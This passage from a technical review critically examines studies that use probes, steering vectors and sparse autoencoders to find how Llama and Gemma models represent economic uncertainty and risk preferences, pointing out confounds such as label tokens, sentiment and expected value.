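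$$(\mu_H-\mu_L)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(h-\frac{\mu_H+\mu_L}{2}\right)>0$$

Compared with the simple classifier, the probe moves the boundary from zero to the midpoint of the training classes. It also multiplies the direction by the inverse of *Σ*, which tilts it.

So the 95.5% comes from a different direction, calculated from the same training vectors, rather than from the templated direction with a better threshold. Wang and colleagues do not steer with this other direction, and they don't report how much of the improvement comes from the boundary and how much from the tilt. Marks and Tegmark instead subtract each dataset's average before classifying, and they apply the correction with *Σ* only when the test and training statements come from the same dataset. Doing the same here would have shown how well the templated direction itself sorts Claude's statements.

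Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the direction perfectly separates held-out statements both within and across the two sets. That is true of the direction from the Claude-written statements, but the templated direction misclassifies a third of the Claude-written statements, and even the mass-mean probe misclassifies nine of the 200.

The asymmetry makes the direction from the Claude-written statements the better candidate for a general representation. It classified all 200 templated statements correctly. Those statements have only ten different endings, so this is weaker evidence than 200 independent correct answers, but guessing would classify all ten correctly only about one time in a thousand. The direction also classified the low-uncertainty statements correctly despite the phrases "chaotic interplay" and "moving pieces", although Claude's statements were not chosen to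 make it ignore such phrases.

The direction's perfect score on the Claude-written test statements is also some evidence that it represents more than the words for uncertainty. Wang and colleagues asked for wide numerical ranges as one way to express uncertainty, so some of the statements probably convey it in figures. But the researchers do not break down the results by type of expression or say how many statements give a range without a hedge.

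### Steering the label

Classification shows that information is present, so Wang and colleagues next tested whether changing it changes the model's answer. They multiplied the direction by a number *α* between −10 and 10, added the result to the vector at the prompt's last token, and recorded the model's next word.

When the templated direction is applied to Claude's statements, the model's answers stay correct at strengths from −2 to 2. By a strength of 7 it labels every statement HIGH, and by −7 it labels every statement LOW. It never answers with any other word. When the direction and statements come from the same set, every answer is HIGH by about 6.5 and LOW by about −6. When the Claude-written direction is applied to the templated statements, every answer is HIGH at 6 and LOW at −6.

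Steering with opposite signs has opposite effects and the output stays readable, so it works by the usual standard. Wang and colleagues call this strong evidence that the model relies on a shared, universal representation.

The templated direction gives a reason to doubt that. It steers the Claude-written statements completely, even though it misclassifies two thirds of the low-uncertainty ones, so a direction can evidently control an answer without being a good measure of the property the answer is about.

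Marks and Tegmark ran into the same puzzle with a direction derived from text that had nothing to do with truth and differed only in whether the last token was likely or unlikely. The direction separated true from false statements poorly on many of their datasets. Yet adding it to false statements in LLaMA-2 13B moved the model 70% of the way to the answers it gives for true ones. They suspected this worked because the true statements in that test were also more likely as text. In economic text, uncertainty is similarly correlated with bad news.

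*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the two groups of training vectors are clearly separate. Wang and colleagues' two groups are clearly separate, so steering was likely to succeed regardless of which property separates them.

The size of these pushes is also unclear. Wang and colleagues rescale *d* to length one without reporting its original length, so a reader can't tell whether a strength of 7 is close to the real difference between a certain and an uncertain statement or many times larger. Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, scaled each direction so that, by the probe's measure, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one.

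This matters because a steering vector much longer than the model's natural activation changes can affect the output in a way that those changes don't. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to translate from English to Spanish. Their effective vector was 26 times as long as the median change that the right prompt produced at the same place. When they shortened it to the natural length, its effect fell from 82% of the reference effect to 2%.

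Wang and colleagues did not test random directions either. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, require that a direction favours its own concept over a control concept, that the control's direction does the reverse, and that random directions do neither. Random directions often have very little effect. In Tigges and colleagues' patching tests, one changed the model's preference by less than 1%. But long ones can have an effect. In Shih and colleagues' Llama experiment, a random direction as long as the steering vector pushed the answer the wrong way by about a third of the reference effect. A random direction is unlikely to flip every statement both ways, as Wang and colleagues' directions do, but a sentiment direction might, and they did not test one.

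### Uncertainty or the word "HIGH"

In every labelling prompt, the correct answer for an uncertain statement is HIGH. The vectors for uncertain statements may differ from the others both because the statements are more uncertain and because the model is about to output a different word. Averaging preserves both differences, so the resulting direction could mostly push the model to answer "HIGH". Adding it just before the model answers would then flip the label without changing how the model represents the statement's uncertainty.

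Taking the direction from the full stop weakens this objection slightly, because the next word there is not yet HIGH or LOW. But the prompt already contains the question by that point, and Wang and colleagues conclude from the patching results that the model has encoded its answer by the middle layers.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found this kind of problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, where they steered two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They randomised whether A or B stood for the behaviour they wanted, so that the direction would not just encode a letter. Even so, steering often worked better when the behaviour had one letter than when it had the other. Wang and colleagues did not randomise their labels.

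Shih and colleagues measured how much of a steering effect follows the meaning of an answer and how much sticks to its label. They gave the correct answer one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Let *g* with index 0 and *g* with index 1 be the change that steering causes in the model's preference for the first label under the two assignments. Then

$$S=\frac{g_0-g_1}{2}, \qquad T=\frac{g_0+g_1}{2}$$

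where *S* is the part that follows the meaning and *T* the part that stays with the label. A vector that supplied only the meaning would have a positive *S* and a *T* of zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, *S* was −0.25 and *T* was about 0.23, so the effect did not follow the meaning when the labels changed places.

These were word tasks such as translation, and the base model followed the swapped labels on only 70% of items even without steering. The result makes the objection serious because the same thing happened in a close relative of Wang and colleagues' model, but it doesn't establish that their direction behaves the same way. Swapping the meanings of HIGH and LOW would test this directly.

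### Dividing $1,000

Wang and colleagues' best reply to the label objection is an investment task in which the model doesn't answer HIGH or LOW. They adapted it from *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025). Llama 3.1 8B plays a financial analyst who splits $1,000 between US Treasuries and one company's stock. The prompt gives the company's sector, market value, recent return, volatility and beta (how strongly the stock moves with the market). In some runs it also includes an excerpt from the company's latest earnings call. The model gives one sentence of reasoning, then the dollar amount to invest in the stock.

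There were 40 real excerpts, each with a label for high or low uncertainty, and 10 runs per company. Wang and colleagues first measured the effect of the excerpts without any steering, using the regression

$$y_{irt}=a_s+\beta_1\,\text{stm}_{it}+\beta_2\,\text{high}_i+\beta_3\,(\text{stm}\times\text{high})_{it}+\gamma X_i+\varepsilon_{irt}$$

where *y* is the percentage in stock for company *i* in run *r* under condition *t*. The variable stm is 1 if the prompt includes the excerpt, and high is 1 if the company's excerpt is a high-uncertainty one. *X* contains the financial data, and *a* with index *s* allows each sector its own average. The term with *β*₂ absorbs any difference between the two groups of companies that exists even when the model doesn't see the excerpts.

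A high-uncertainty excerpt lowered the share in stock by 14.0 percentage points relative to a low-uncertainty excerpt, but by only 5.5 points relative to no excerpt. A low-uncertainty excerpt therefore raised the share by about 8.5 points, which accounts for most of the 14.0-point gap. Either reassurance or good news in the low-uncertainty excerpts could explain this increase.

The standard errors make the estimate look more precise than it is because, although they allow for unequal variance, they treat every run as independent. Ten runs with the same company and the same excerpt mostly repeat one observation. If runs for the same company have a correlation of 0.8, for example, the standard error for a comparison between companies should be about 2.9 times as large. Grouping the errors by company would solve this. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*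 (2026), another steering study, groups its errors by test problem to account for repeated measurements.

For the steering test, Wang and colleagues kept each prompt's text fixed and added the direction to every token at layer 12, using integer strengths from −5 to 5. They write that they used the direction from the Claude-written statements, but the graph's caption lists the templated one. Positive strengths generally shifted money from stock to Treasuries and negative strengths did the reverse, after both high- and low-uncertainty excerpts.

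The exception is a strength of 1, at which the model bought more stock. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be noise. At strengths beyond 4 in either direction, the model often ignored the instructions and allocated more than $1,000. That leaves four usable positive strengths, one of which has the wrong effect. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering typically rises with strength and then falls as the output deteriorates, which fits the breakdown at 5 but not the reversal at 1. The reversal would be more worrying if 1 were close to the natural difference between certain and uncertain statements, but Wang and colleagues don't report that difference.

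Despite these problems, the task answers part of the label objection. There is no obvious reason why a direction that only made the model say "HIGH" would shift money into Treasuries. If anything, it might have raised the dollar figure for the stock, which instead fell. However, the prompt describes Treasuries as "low risk" and the stock as "higher risk", so adding a direction linked to the word "high" to every token could make the stock's risk more prominent, even if the model's estimate of the company's prospects stayed the same.

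### Bad news and caution

An investor would also buy less stock after bad news, and the excerpts that Wang and colleagues print make this explanation hard to rule out. Two of them concern the same government shutdown. General Dynamics, in the high-uncertainty group, says it is unclear how its cash flow will suffer. Northrop Grumman, in the low-uncertainty group, reports strong growth and sales above the top of its forecast range. An investor who cared only about expected profit would prefer Northrop Grumman. Not every excerpt fits this pattern, since the low-uncertainty group also includes Starbucks, whose profit margin had fallen by five percentage points.

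The excerpts do not rule out a response to vocabulary. Three of the four printed high-uncertainty excerpts contain "uncertain" or "uncertainties", and none of the four low-uncertainty excerpts do. The real excerpts are also not fully independent of the synthetic data, because the General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman passages appear, in nearly the same words, among the examples that Wang and colleagues gave Claude.

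Steering removes the differences between excerpts, because the text stays fixed while the direction changes, but it does not remove tone from the direction itself. Tigges and colleagues found that a single direction captures much of the difference between positive and negative text in the smaller models they studied. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, that direction treated "doubt" and "uncertain" as negative words, even in sentences that later turned out to be positive. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that used linear probes to read sentiment from LLaMA-family models at many layers and sizes. Llama 3.1 8B probably has a sentiment direction too, and uncertainty words may well lie towards its negative end. Wang and colleagues do not report how closely their uncertainty direction aligns with it. They give the model a definition that separates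 uncertainty from sentiment, but the model may still mix the two internally.

Other internal changes also affect investment decisions. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), a study of five open models, found that changing a single number in a model's internal vectors steadily shifts its decisions between buying and selling. The paper describes this number as a control for investment bias, without reference to how uncertain a company's future is. If Wang and colleagues' direction overlaps with a similar control in Llama, it could make the model pessimistic about stocks in general.

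Caution is harder to separate from uncertainty, since a cautious investor and one who expects a wide spread of outcomes both choose Treasuries. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and three other chat models in two games. The model chose how many cards to turn over, or how many times to pump up a balloon, before a loss wiped out its gains. Directions from instructions to take or avoid risk changed these choices, but only 32% of the effect remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues from the directions, such as a preference for larger quantities. In Wang and colleagues' task the answer is also a quantity, so a direction that simply favours smaller numbers would look like caution. Asking for the amount in Treasuries instead of the amount in stock would distinguish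 the two, because a more cautious model would then give a larger number.

Another result from the same experiments is more favourable to Wang and colleagues. Kocielnik and colleagues also built directions from descriptions of daring and cautious people. These changed how the models described themselves in questionnaires, but none of 40 tests showed them affecting the games clearly more than random directions did. A direction taken from descriptions of risk-taking therefore doesn't necessarily change risky choices. This makes it more notable that Wang and colleagues' direction, taken from business statements, changed an investment, but it is hard to know how notable without random directions for comparison.

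### Business statements only

Both sets and the 40 real excerpts consist of statements about business and the economy. The direction transfers from one set to the other, so it still works when the style changes. But the experiment did not test whether it responds to uncertainty in other kinds of text, so calling it "universal" goes beyond the evidence.

A representation tied only to wording could pass these tests if it covered phrases such as "moving pieces", "lower visibility" and "stopped trying to call the exact quarter". It would most likely fail on forecasts that give a wide range of figures without a hedge, but Wang and colleagues do not analyse those separately.

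They also didn't test any text about betting, such as the sentence about Maria's coin toss. That sentence's vector at the full stop might lie far towards "high" along the Claude-written direction, or no further than the vector for a sentence in which Maria pays a $1,000 bill.

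## Risk words compared with gambles in Gemma 2 9B

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) studied bets for money using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They built one direction from words such as "danger" and "safety" and two more from the model's responses to gambles. Adding either gamble direction to the residual stream changed how often the model preferred a gamble to a sure amount, while adding the word direction barely changed it.

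The gamble directions follow the model's preference for a bet, not how widely the bet's outcomes spread, and the word direction's own weaknesses are enough to explain why it failed. So these results don't establish that the model represents uncertainty words and uncertain situations separately, though they may seem to.

### The word direction

Zhu and colleagues listed 20 risk words and 19 safety words, ran them through the model and saved the residual-stream vectors at many layers. They subtracted the safety vectors from the risk vectors and averaged the differences. The Llama direction came from the same method applied to full sentences.

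Half of the risk words, including "danger", "loss", "threat", "peril" and "accident", are closer in meaning to harm than to an uncertain outcome. Others, such as "uncertainty", "volatility" and "unpredictability", fit the definition of economic uncertainty, and "daring" describes a person's attitude. The safety words are just as mixed, with "certainty" and "predictability" alongside "gain", "refuge" and "prudence". Since "loss" is a risk word and "gain" is a safety word, the direction must partly separate bad outcomes from good ones.

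It is also unclear whether such a direction should make the model take more risks or fewer. Zhu and colleagues expected more, but pushing the model towards "danger" and "uncertainty" could just as well make it avoid the gamble, much as the Llama direction moved money out of stock.

### A price for each gamble

For the other two directions, every gamble pays $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities vary. One gamble might offer a 20% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $50 and a 30% chance of nothing. Zhu and colleagues asked the model to describe each gamble's appeal in one word and recorded the model's internal vectors. They then used two methods to score each gamble's appeal to the model.

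The simpler number is the model's answer when it is given $100 and asked for the most it would pay to take part in the gamble. Zhu and colleagues treat this answer as the model's certainty equivalent. Strictly speaking, it is a buying price, which can be slightly lower because a player who pays and then wins nothing ends up poorer than before. For someone who has $100 and values money logarithmically, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50, a certainty equivalent of about $41 and a buying price of about $38. A price below the expected value still indicates risk aversion.

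### A chain of 3,000 choices

The other number comes from the model's choices. Zhu and colleagues gave the model two gambles and asked it to pick one. They kept the gamble it picked, replaced the other with a new random one, and asked again, 3,000 times in all. The prompts didn't include the model's earlier choices, and the order of the two gambles was random.

The method treats each choice as a matter of probability. If *z* is the current gamble and *z′* the new one, the model switches with probability

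$$A(z',z)=\frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z)+\pi(z')}$$

where *π* is how strongly the model favours a gamble. Statisticians call this the Barker acceptance rule. Suppose that the model favours gamble X twice as strongly as gamble Y. Offered both, it takes X two times out of three. The chain therefore moves from Y to X twice as readily as from X to Y, and the moves in the two directions can only balance if the chain spends twice as long at X. In symbols,

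$$\pi(z)\,A(z',z)=\frac{\pi(z)\,\pi(z')}{\pi(z)+\pi(z')}=\pi(z')\,A(z,z')$$

The middle expression stays the same when *z* and *z′* swap places, so the balance holds for every pair. After enough choices, the time the chain has spent at each gamble is proportional to *π*, wherever the chain started. A map of the chosen gambles then shows the model's preferences.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths had already used such a chain with GPT-4 in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024). They state that the procedure must be as likely to propose *z′* from *z* as *z* from *z′*, and that the model's choices must follow the Barker rule. Drawing each new gamble uniformly at random from all possible gambles meets the first condition. The second is an assumption about the model. If the model always took the better gamble, the chain would soon reach a nearly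 certain $100 and stay there, revealing little about how the model ranks the other gambles.

### From preferences to directions

To turn the preferences into directions, Zhu and colleagues predicted each gamble's score *s* from its internal vector *h* with a method called Lasso regression. In outline, it finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

$$\sum_i\left(s_i-b-w\cdot h_i\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

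The last term penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. Zhu and colleagues used a penalty *λ* of 10. They rescaled the weights to length one to get the direction. They did this once with the prices and once with the preferences from the chain, using the same internal vectors both times.

The design has an advantage over the Llama experiment. Every prompt contains the words "gambling" and "chance", and only the percentages change between gambles, so the regression can't find a direction that merely separates uncertain-sounding text from certain-sounding text.

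### Four choices between a gamble and a sure amount

Zhu and colleagues tested the directions on four choices from classic research on human risk-taking. A gamble that pays *x* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, has

$$\mu=px,\qquad \sigma=|x|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

An 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected value of $3,200 and a standard deviation of 4,000 × 0.4, or $1,600. A 5% chance of $100 has an expected value of $5 and a standard deviation of about $21.80.

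| Gamble | Expected value | Standard deviation | Sure alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | $3,200 | $1,600 | Win $3,000 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $21.80 | Win $5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | −$3,200 | $1,600 | Lose $3,000 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | $21.80 | Lose $5 |

In the two small bets, the gamble and the sure amount have the same expected value, so the choice depends only on how the model treats spread and on any bias it has. In the large bets, the gamble's expected value is $200 higher than the sure amount when the model can win and $200 lower when it can lose. Averaged over the four choices, the gambles have no advantage in expected value. This makes them a good test, since a direction that only made the model better at calculating expected values would increase its preference for the gamble in one large bet and reduce it equally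 in the other.

The model had to answer with the letter A or B. Zhu and colleagues added each direction at every token, multiplied by numbers from −900 to 900, and read the probability of each letter. They summarised the effect as

$$\text{steerability}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(p_i^{+}-p_i^{-}\right)$$

where *p* is the probability of choosing gamble *i* under positive or negative steering of the same strength. Both gamble directions made the model choose more gambles with a positive sign and fewer with a negative one. The word direction had little effect with either sign.

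For each direction, Zhu and colleagues used the layer with the highest steerability on these same four choices. They did not compare the results with random directions, and even an irrelevant direction would probably show some effect at the best of 42 layers. But they chose the word direction's layer the same way and it still had little effect, so this choice of layers is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Choosing the highest score could also miss an effect of the word direction. If that direction made the model more cautious at some layer, as "danger" might, its steerability there would be negative, and they would not have chosen that layer.

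The option letters are another weakness of this test. In the prompt that Zhu and colleagues print, the gamble is option A and the sure amount is option B. They mention randomising the order for the chain but not for this test. If the order was fixed, a direction that simply favoured the letter A would look like a preference for risk. The best layers were 39 for both gamble directions and 41 for the word direction. These are close to the end of the model, where steering can do little except change the probabilities of the next token.

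A replication with the smaller Gemma 2 2B does not help, because the model chose the gamble every time and none of the directions changed that. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. A ceiling explains why positive steering could not raise the share of gambles, but not why negative steering failed to lower it.

### Risk ratings for 150 everyday events

Zhu and colleagues also asked the model to rate how risky 150 events are, from 1 to 7. The events include bungee jumping, betting at the horse races and passing off somebody else's work as one's own. The word direction did better on this task than on the gambles.

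With positive steering, the chain's direction had a slightly stronger effect than the price direction (*t* = 2.41 over the 150 events), and both had much stronger effects than the word direction. With negative steering, the chain's direction was again the strongest, but the word direction clearly beat the price direction (*t* = 16.70). In Gemma 2 2B, the word direction beat the price direction with both positive and negative steering. Of the two gamble directions, only the chain's consistently beat the word direction, although Zhu and colleagues write in their discussion that both "consistently outperformed" it in all their tasks.

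The chain's direction, which was made from bets, had an advantage on short phrases like "bungee jumping". That would be unexpected if the model kept words and situations apart. The results fit a simpler explanation, that the three directions differ in quality. But the ratings are hard to interpret because it isn't clear how each direction should change them. Adding "risk" to the model's vectors should raise the ratings, while adding a liking for risk might lower them, since people who enjoy a risk often play it down.

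The model's sentences suggest the latter. Zhu and colleagues had it complete phrases such as "I think cheating on an exam". With positive steering along the chain's direction, it more often wrote "slightly risky" or "a minor offense", and with negative steering it was more disapproving. The examples they print don't fit this pattern as clearly, since one positively steered completion calls cheating "a very bad idea", while the negatively steered one says only that it "is wrong". The ratings and the sentences also concern harm and wrongdoing more than the spread of possible outcomes. Plagiarism is risky in the everyday sense, but a rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't mean the model expects a wide range of outcomes.

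Steering worked best on the ratings at layer 2 for the word direction, layer 8 for the chain's direction and layer 28 for the price direction. Zhu and colleagues conclude that risk perception is easier to change in early layers and choices in late ones, and compare this with the human brain, where perception comes before decision. But layer 28 of 42 is not early, and the tasks also differ in whether the answer is a letter or a number.

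The steering strength may also matter. Residual-stream vectors usually grow longer with depth, so adding a vector of length 900 changes the stream proportionally more at layer 2 than at layer 39. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling its steering vectors to 3% of the length of the stream's vectors at each layer, then multiplying them by at most 2. Zhu and colleagues do not report how long the stream's vectors are.

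### Liking a gamble and seeing its spread

Even if every one of these effects is real, the gamble directions would not show how the model represents uncertainty. A common way to write an agent's value *W* for a gamble is

$$W=\mu-bR$$

where *μ* is the expected value, *R* is how risky the gamble seems to the agent, and *b* is how much the agent dislikes risk. A choice depends on the product *bR*, so a steered model that accepts more gambles may have a lower *R* or a lower *b*.

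Weber and Milliman (1997) studied this problem in people. In *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, they asked whether people who take more risks in one situation than in another have changed their attitude or see the options as less risky. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* relates a model's choices to its own estimate of the risk. Zhu and colleagues collected both choices and risk ratings, but for different things, and did not ask the steered model how risky the four gambles were.

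There may be a third reason to refuse a gamble. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone may prefer a small sure amount to a small chance of a large one because they dislike risk or because they have no use for so much money.

The preferences used to find the gamble directions may have little to do with risk at all, because one of these gambles is better than another mostly when its expected value is higher. Nearly anyone would prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, although both have a standard deviation of $30. A risk-neutral model would price every gamble at its expected value, so it would pay $50 for either a certain $50 or an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though their standard deviations are zero and $50. Regressing internal vectors on such prices would produce a direction for a gamble's average payoff, with no reason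 for that direction to include the gamble's spread.

Swapping the probabilities of $0 and $100 changes a gamble's expected value from *μ* to 100 − *μ* but leaves its standard deviation unchanged. Expected value and standard deviation are therefore uncorrelated across the full set of possible gambles, and a direction that predicts one need not predict the other.

Gemma's preferences probably didn't depend only on expected value. If they had, equally preferred gambles would lie along straight parallel lines on the map of its choices. Zhu and colleagues report that the map from the chain fits neither this pattern nor the one predicted by prospect theory, a leading account of human choice. Spread may be part of the reason, as may noise in the 3,000 choices.

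Newer models are closer to risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented currency, and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and remained more risk-averse. For a model like GPT-5.6, a direction built from prices would be useless for finding spread, even if the model represented spread well.

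Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with a probe in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They offered Llama 3.3 70B either 50 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of *n* tokens, with *n* between 10 and 180. They labelled a trial as high in risk-taking if the model chose the gamble, then trained the probe on these labels. But the unsteered model switched to the gamble at around 125 tokens, so the label mostly records whether the prize was large. The gamble's expected value and standard deviation are both *n*/2, so the probe could have learned to read the prize, the average payoff or the spread. Its 82% accuracy on held-out trials is consistent with any of the three.

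Zhu and colleagues' gambles don't have this problem, because their spread and expected value vary separately. Each gamble's standard deviation follows from its three probabilities, so the same internal vectors could be used in a regression for spread instead of preference, but Zhu and colleagues did not run one.

### Why a word direction might fail

The failure of the word direction is weak evidence that the model lacks a shared representation of risk words and gambles, because the two kinds of direction were derived differently. The word direction came from an average difference between isolated words, while the gamble directions came from a regression on complete prompts. Only the gamble directions used the model's own behaviour.

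Words without context tend to make poor directions. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen word, such as "bank" instead of "treasury". One used lists of clues that evoke each word without naming it, such as "teller" and "account". The other used only the two words' input vectors, before any layer had processed them. On a scale from 0 to 2, the clue-based directions scored 1.28 on average and the bare words 0.43. The bare words also disturbed unrelated text much more. Zhu and colleagues did run their words through the model's layers, so their direction is probably better than this baseline, but without context "chance" could still mean either a probability or an opportunity. Abstract words may be especially difficult, since the model separated the clue lists less well for "ambiguity" and "luck" than for concrete words.

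*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes taking a steering vector from the same setting in which it will be used as standard practice. The gamble directions roughly meet this standard, since they came from prompts about gambles and were applied to such prompts, but the word direction was applied in a setting completely unlike the one it came from.

Differences between the models may also partly explain why the Llama direction changed an investment while Gemma's word direction barely changed a bet. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering for risk aversion worked poorly on a Qwen and a Gemma model and better on Llama 3.1 8B. Walsh and Barkett found, with wagers in a smaller Gemma model, that a direction can carry readable information without controlling what the model does.

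Kocielnik and colleagues provide the best reason to take the gap seriously. Directions that they built from a model's own choices in a card or balloon game changed its behaviour in all 16 tests, across four models, with a median effect 42 times the standard deviation of the effects of random directions. These directions hardly changed how the models described themselves, while directions built from descriptions of risk-takers changed the self-descriptions but hardly changed behaviour. So the advantage of choices over descriptions in changing behaviour also appears in models other than Gemma 2 and in tests with random controls.

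But these strong directions kept only 7% of their effect when used on the other game. A direction for the spread of outcomes should work for both cards and balloons, since both games put gains at risk. The choice-based directions seem to capture something more like a policy for one particular game. This is a reason for caution about treating Zhu and colleagues' gamble directions as the model's representation of uncertain situations in general, even though the effects of those directions extended to the risk ratings.

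### The missing comparison

If words and situations have separate representations, the word direction and the gamble directions should be close to right angles. Zhu and colleagues never compared them. Their appendix compares only the two gamble directions with each other, and finds these correlations across the numbers that make up each direction:

| Layer | Correlation between the two gamble directions |
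|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.48 |
| 41 | 0.64 |

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the two directions agreeing more with depth. The early layers are more surprising, because both directions should represent the model's preference for a gamble, yet they are largely opposed at layer 1 and almost unrelated at layer 10. The chain's direction had its greatest effect on the risk ratings at layer 8, close to where the two are almost unrelated, so whatever changed the ratings there was probably not a general preference for risk. Even at layer 41, where the correlation is 0.64, each direction accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

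Kocielnik and colleagues made the comparison that is missing here in their own experiments. Directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-descriptions. When the researchers removed what the choice-based directions shared with the description-based ones, the choice-based directions kept 92% of their effect on behaviour. This supports a separation between describing risk and taking it. However, the descriptions portrayed kinds of people, including one who invests a large share of income in a volatile stock, so the directions built from them may reflect attitude more than the spread of outcomes.

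In fine-tuning experiments, however, vectors learned from choices did line up with words, and in several languages. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* describes training Gemma 3 12B on 288 multiple-choice questions to make it either seek or avoid risk. The training was mostly equivalent to adding a single steering vector. In related experiments, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) translated such vectors directly into the words they make more likely, which included "cautious", "lowering", and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Kannada.

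Fine-tuning can create a link between risk words and choices that the original model did not have, so these vectors don't establish how Gemma 2 9B represents a gamble before fine-tuning. "Cautious" also describes how an agent responds to risk, so even if a model uses the same representation for risk words and choices, that representation may encode risk attitude, and the model may represent the spread of outcomes elsewhere.

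## Risk aversion found with a sparse autoencoder

Zhu and colleagues began with a list of words or a set of gambles and derived a direction from it. A sparse autoencoder reverses this order by first breaking the model's internal vectors into many directions, called features. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, by Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, applies a sparse autoencoder to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the model that Zhu and colleagues used. The November 2026 version reports a feature for risk aversion that gradually moves the model from a stock fund to government bonds.

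The feature seems to affect how the model treats risk. However, Chen and colleagues selected it using texts about risk aversion, and in every choice it changed, the prompt describes one option as riskier than the other. A representation tied to risk words could produce the same results.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network, separate from the language model. Its encoder turns a residual-stream vector *r* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *r* from that list:

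$$z=f(W_e r+b_e),\qquad \hat r=W_d z+b_d$$

The network learns the matrices *W* and the constants *b* during training, and the function *f* sets weak values to zero. Each number in *z* is the activation of one feature. Writing out the decoder shows what a feature contributes:

$$\hat r=b_d+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

where *d* with index *j* is column *j* of the decoder's matrix. The decoder thus describes the vector as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature. To steer with a feature, a researcher adds a multiple of its direction to the stream.

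Training minimises

$$\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

over many vectors from ordinary text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features and charges *λ* for each. Without that charge, an autoencoder with more features than the vector has numbers could copy *r* perfectly and find nothing meaningful. The charge favours directions that recur across many texts, because a few of them can then describe each vector.

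Chen and colleagues use an autoencoder that Google DeepMind trained on layer 20 of the model's 42. Each vector at that layer has 3,584 numbers, and the autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which about 81 are active at a typical token. Google DeepMind (2024) illustrates the method with a feature that activates on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". These words have little in common except that they belong to idioms, so a feature can respond to more than one word. But training does not guarantee that a feature matches a human concept or that the model uses it.

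### Sorting features into economic topics

The usual way to label a feature is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Chen and colleagues started with the labels instead. They chose 46 economic topics, including Inflation, Hedging and Risk Aversion, and had GPT write short phrases about each one in the style of a financial journalist. They ran the phrases through Gemma and recorded *A*, the average activation of each feature *j* on each topic *k*. They then calculated

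$$\pi_{kj}=\frac{\max(0,\,A_{kj}-\bar A_j)}{\sum_{m}\max(0,\,A_{mj}-\bar A_j)},\qquad s_{kj}=A_{kj}\,\pi_{kj}$$

where the bar marks the feature's average over all topics. *π* is the share of the feature's above-average activation that falls on topic *k*. The score *s* is high if the feature responds strongly to that topic and weakly to most others, and each feature goes to the topic with its highest score.

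Suppose a feature has an average activation of 10 on Risk Aversion, 5 on Hedging and zero on the other 44 topics. Its shares are about 0.67 and 0.33, so it scores 6.7 for Risk Aversion and 1.7 for Hedging and is assigned to Risk Aversion.

Chen and colleagues dropped features that responded to too many topics. Within each topic, they kept the highest-scoring features that together made up 80% of the total score. That left 7,278 features, 5.6% of the original set.

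### From a stock fund to Treasuries

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with risk aversion. The prompt asked the model to answer 1 or 2 to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500, described as "higher risk, potentially higher return", and US Treasuries, described as "low risk, low return". As the researchers raised the feature's activation, the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. When they instead told the model in the prompt to be more risk-averse by 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, its choices changed abruptly. They found the same pattern when the choice was between a start-up and a municipal bond fund. The choices of the much larger GPT-5.5 also changed abruptly when it was given instructions.

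The smooth curve is less informative than it looks, because Chen and colleagues chose the steering strengths to produce one. Let *L* be the log-odds of the safe option (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other option), and let *g* be the rate at which *L* initially rises with the steering strength *α*. To reach a target probability *q*, they set

$$\alpha=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(q)-L(0)}{g}$$

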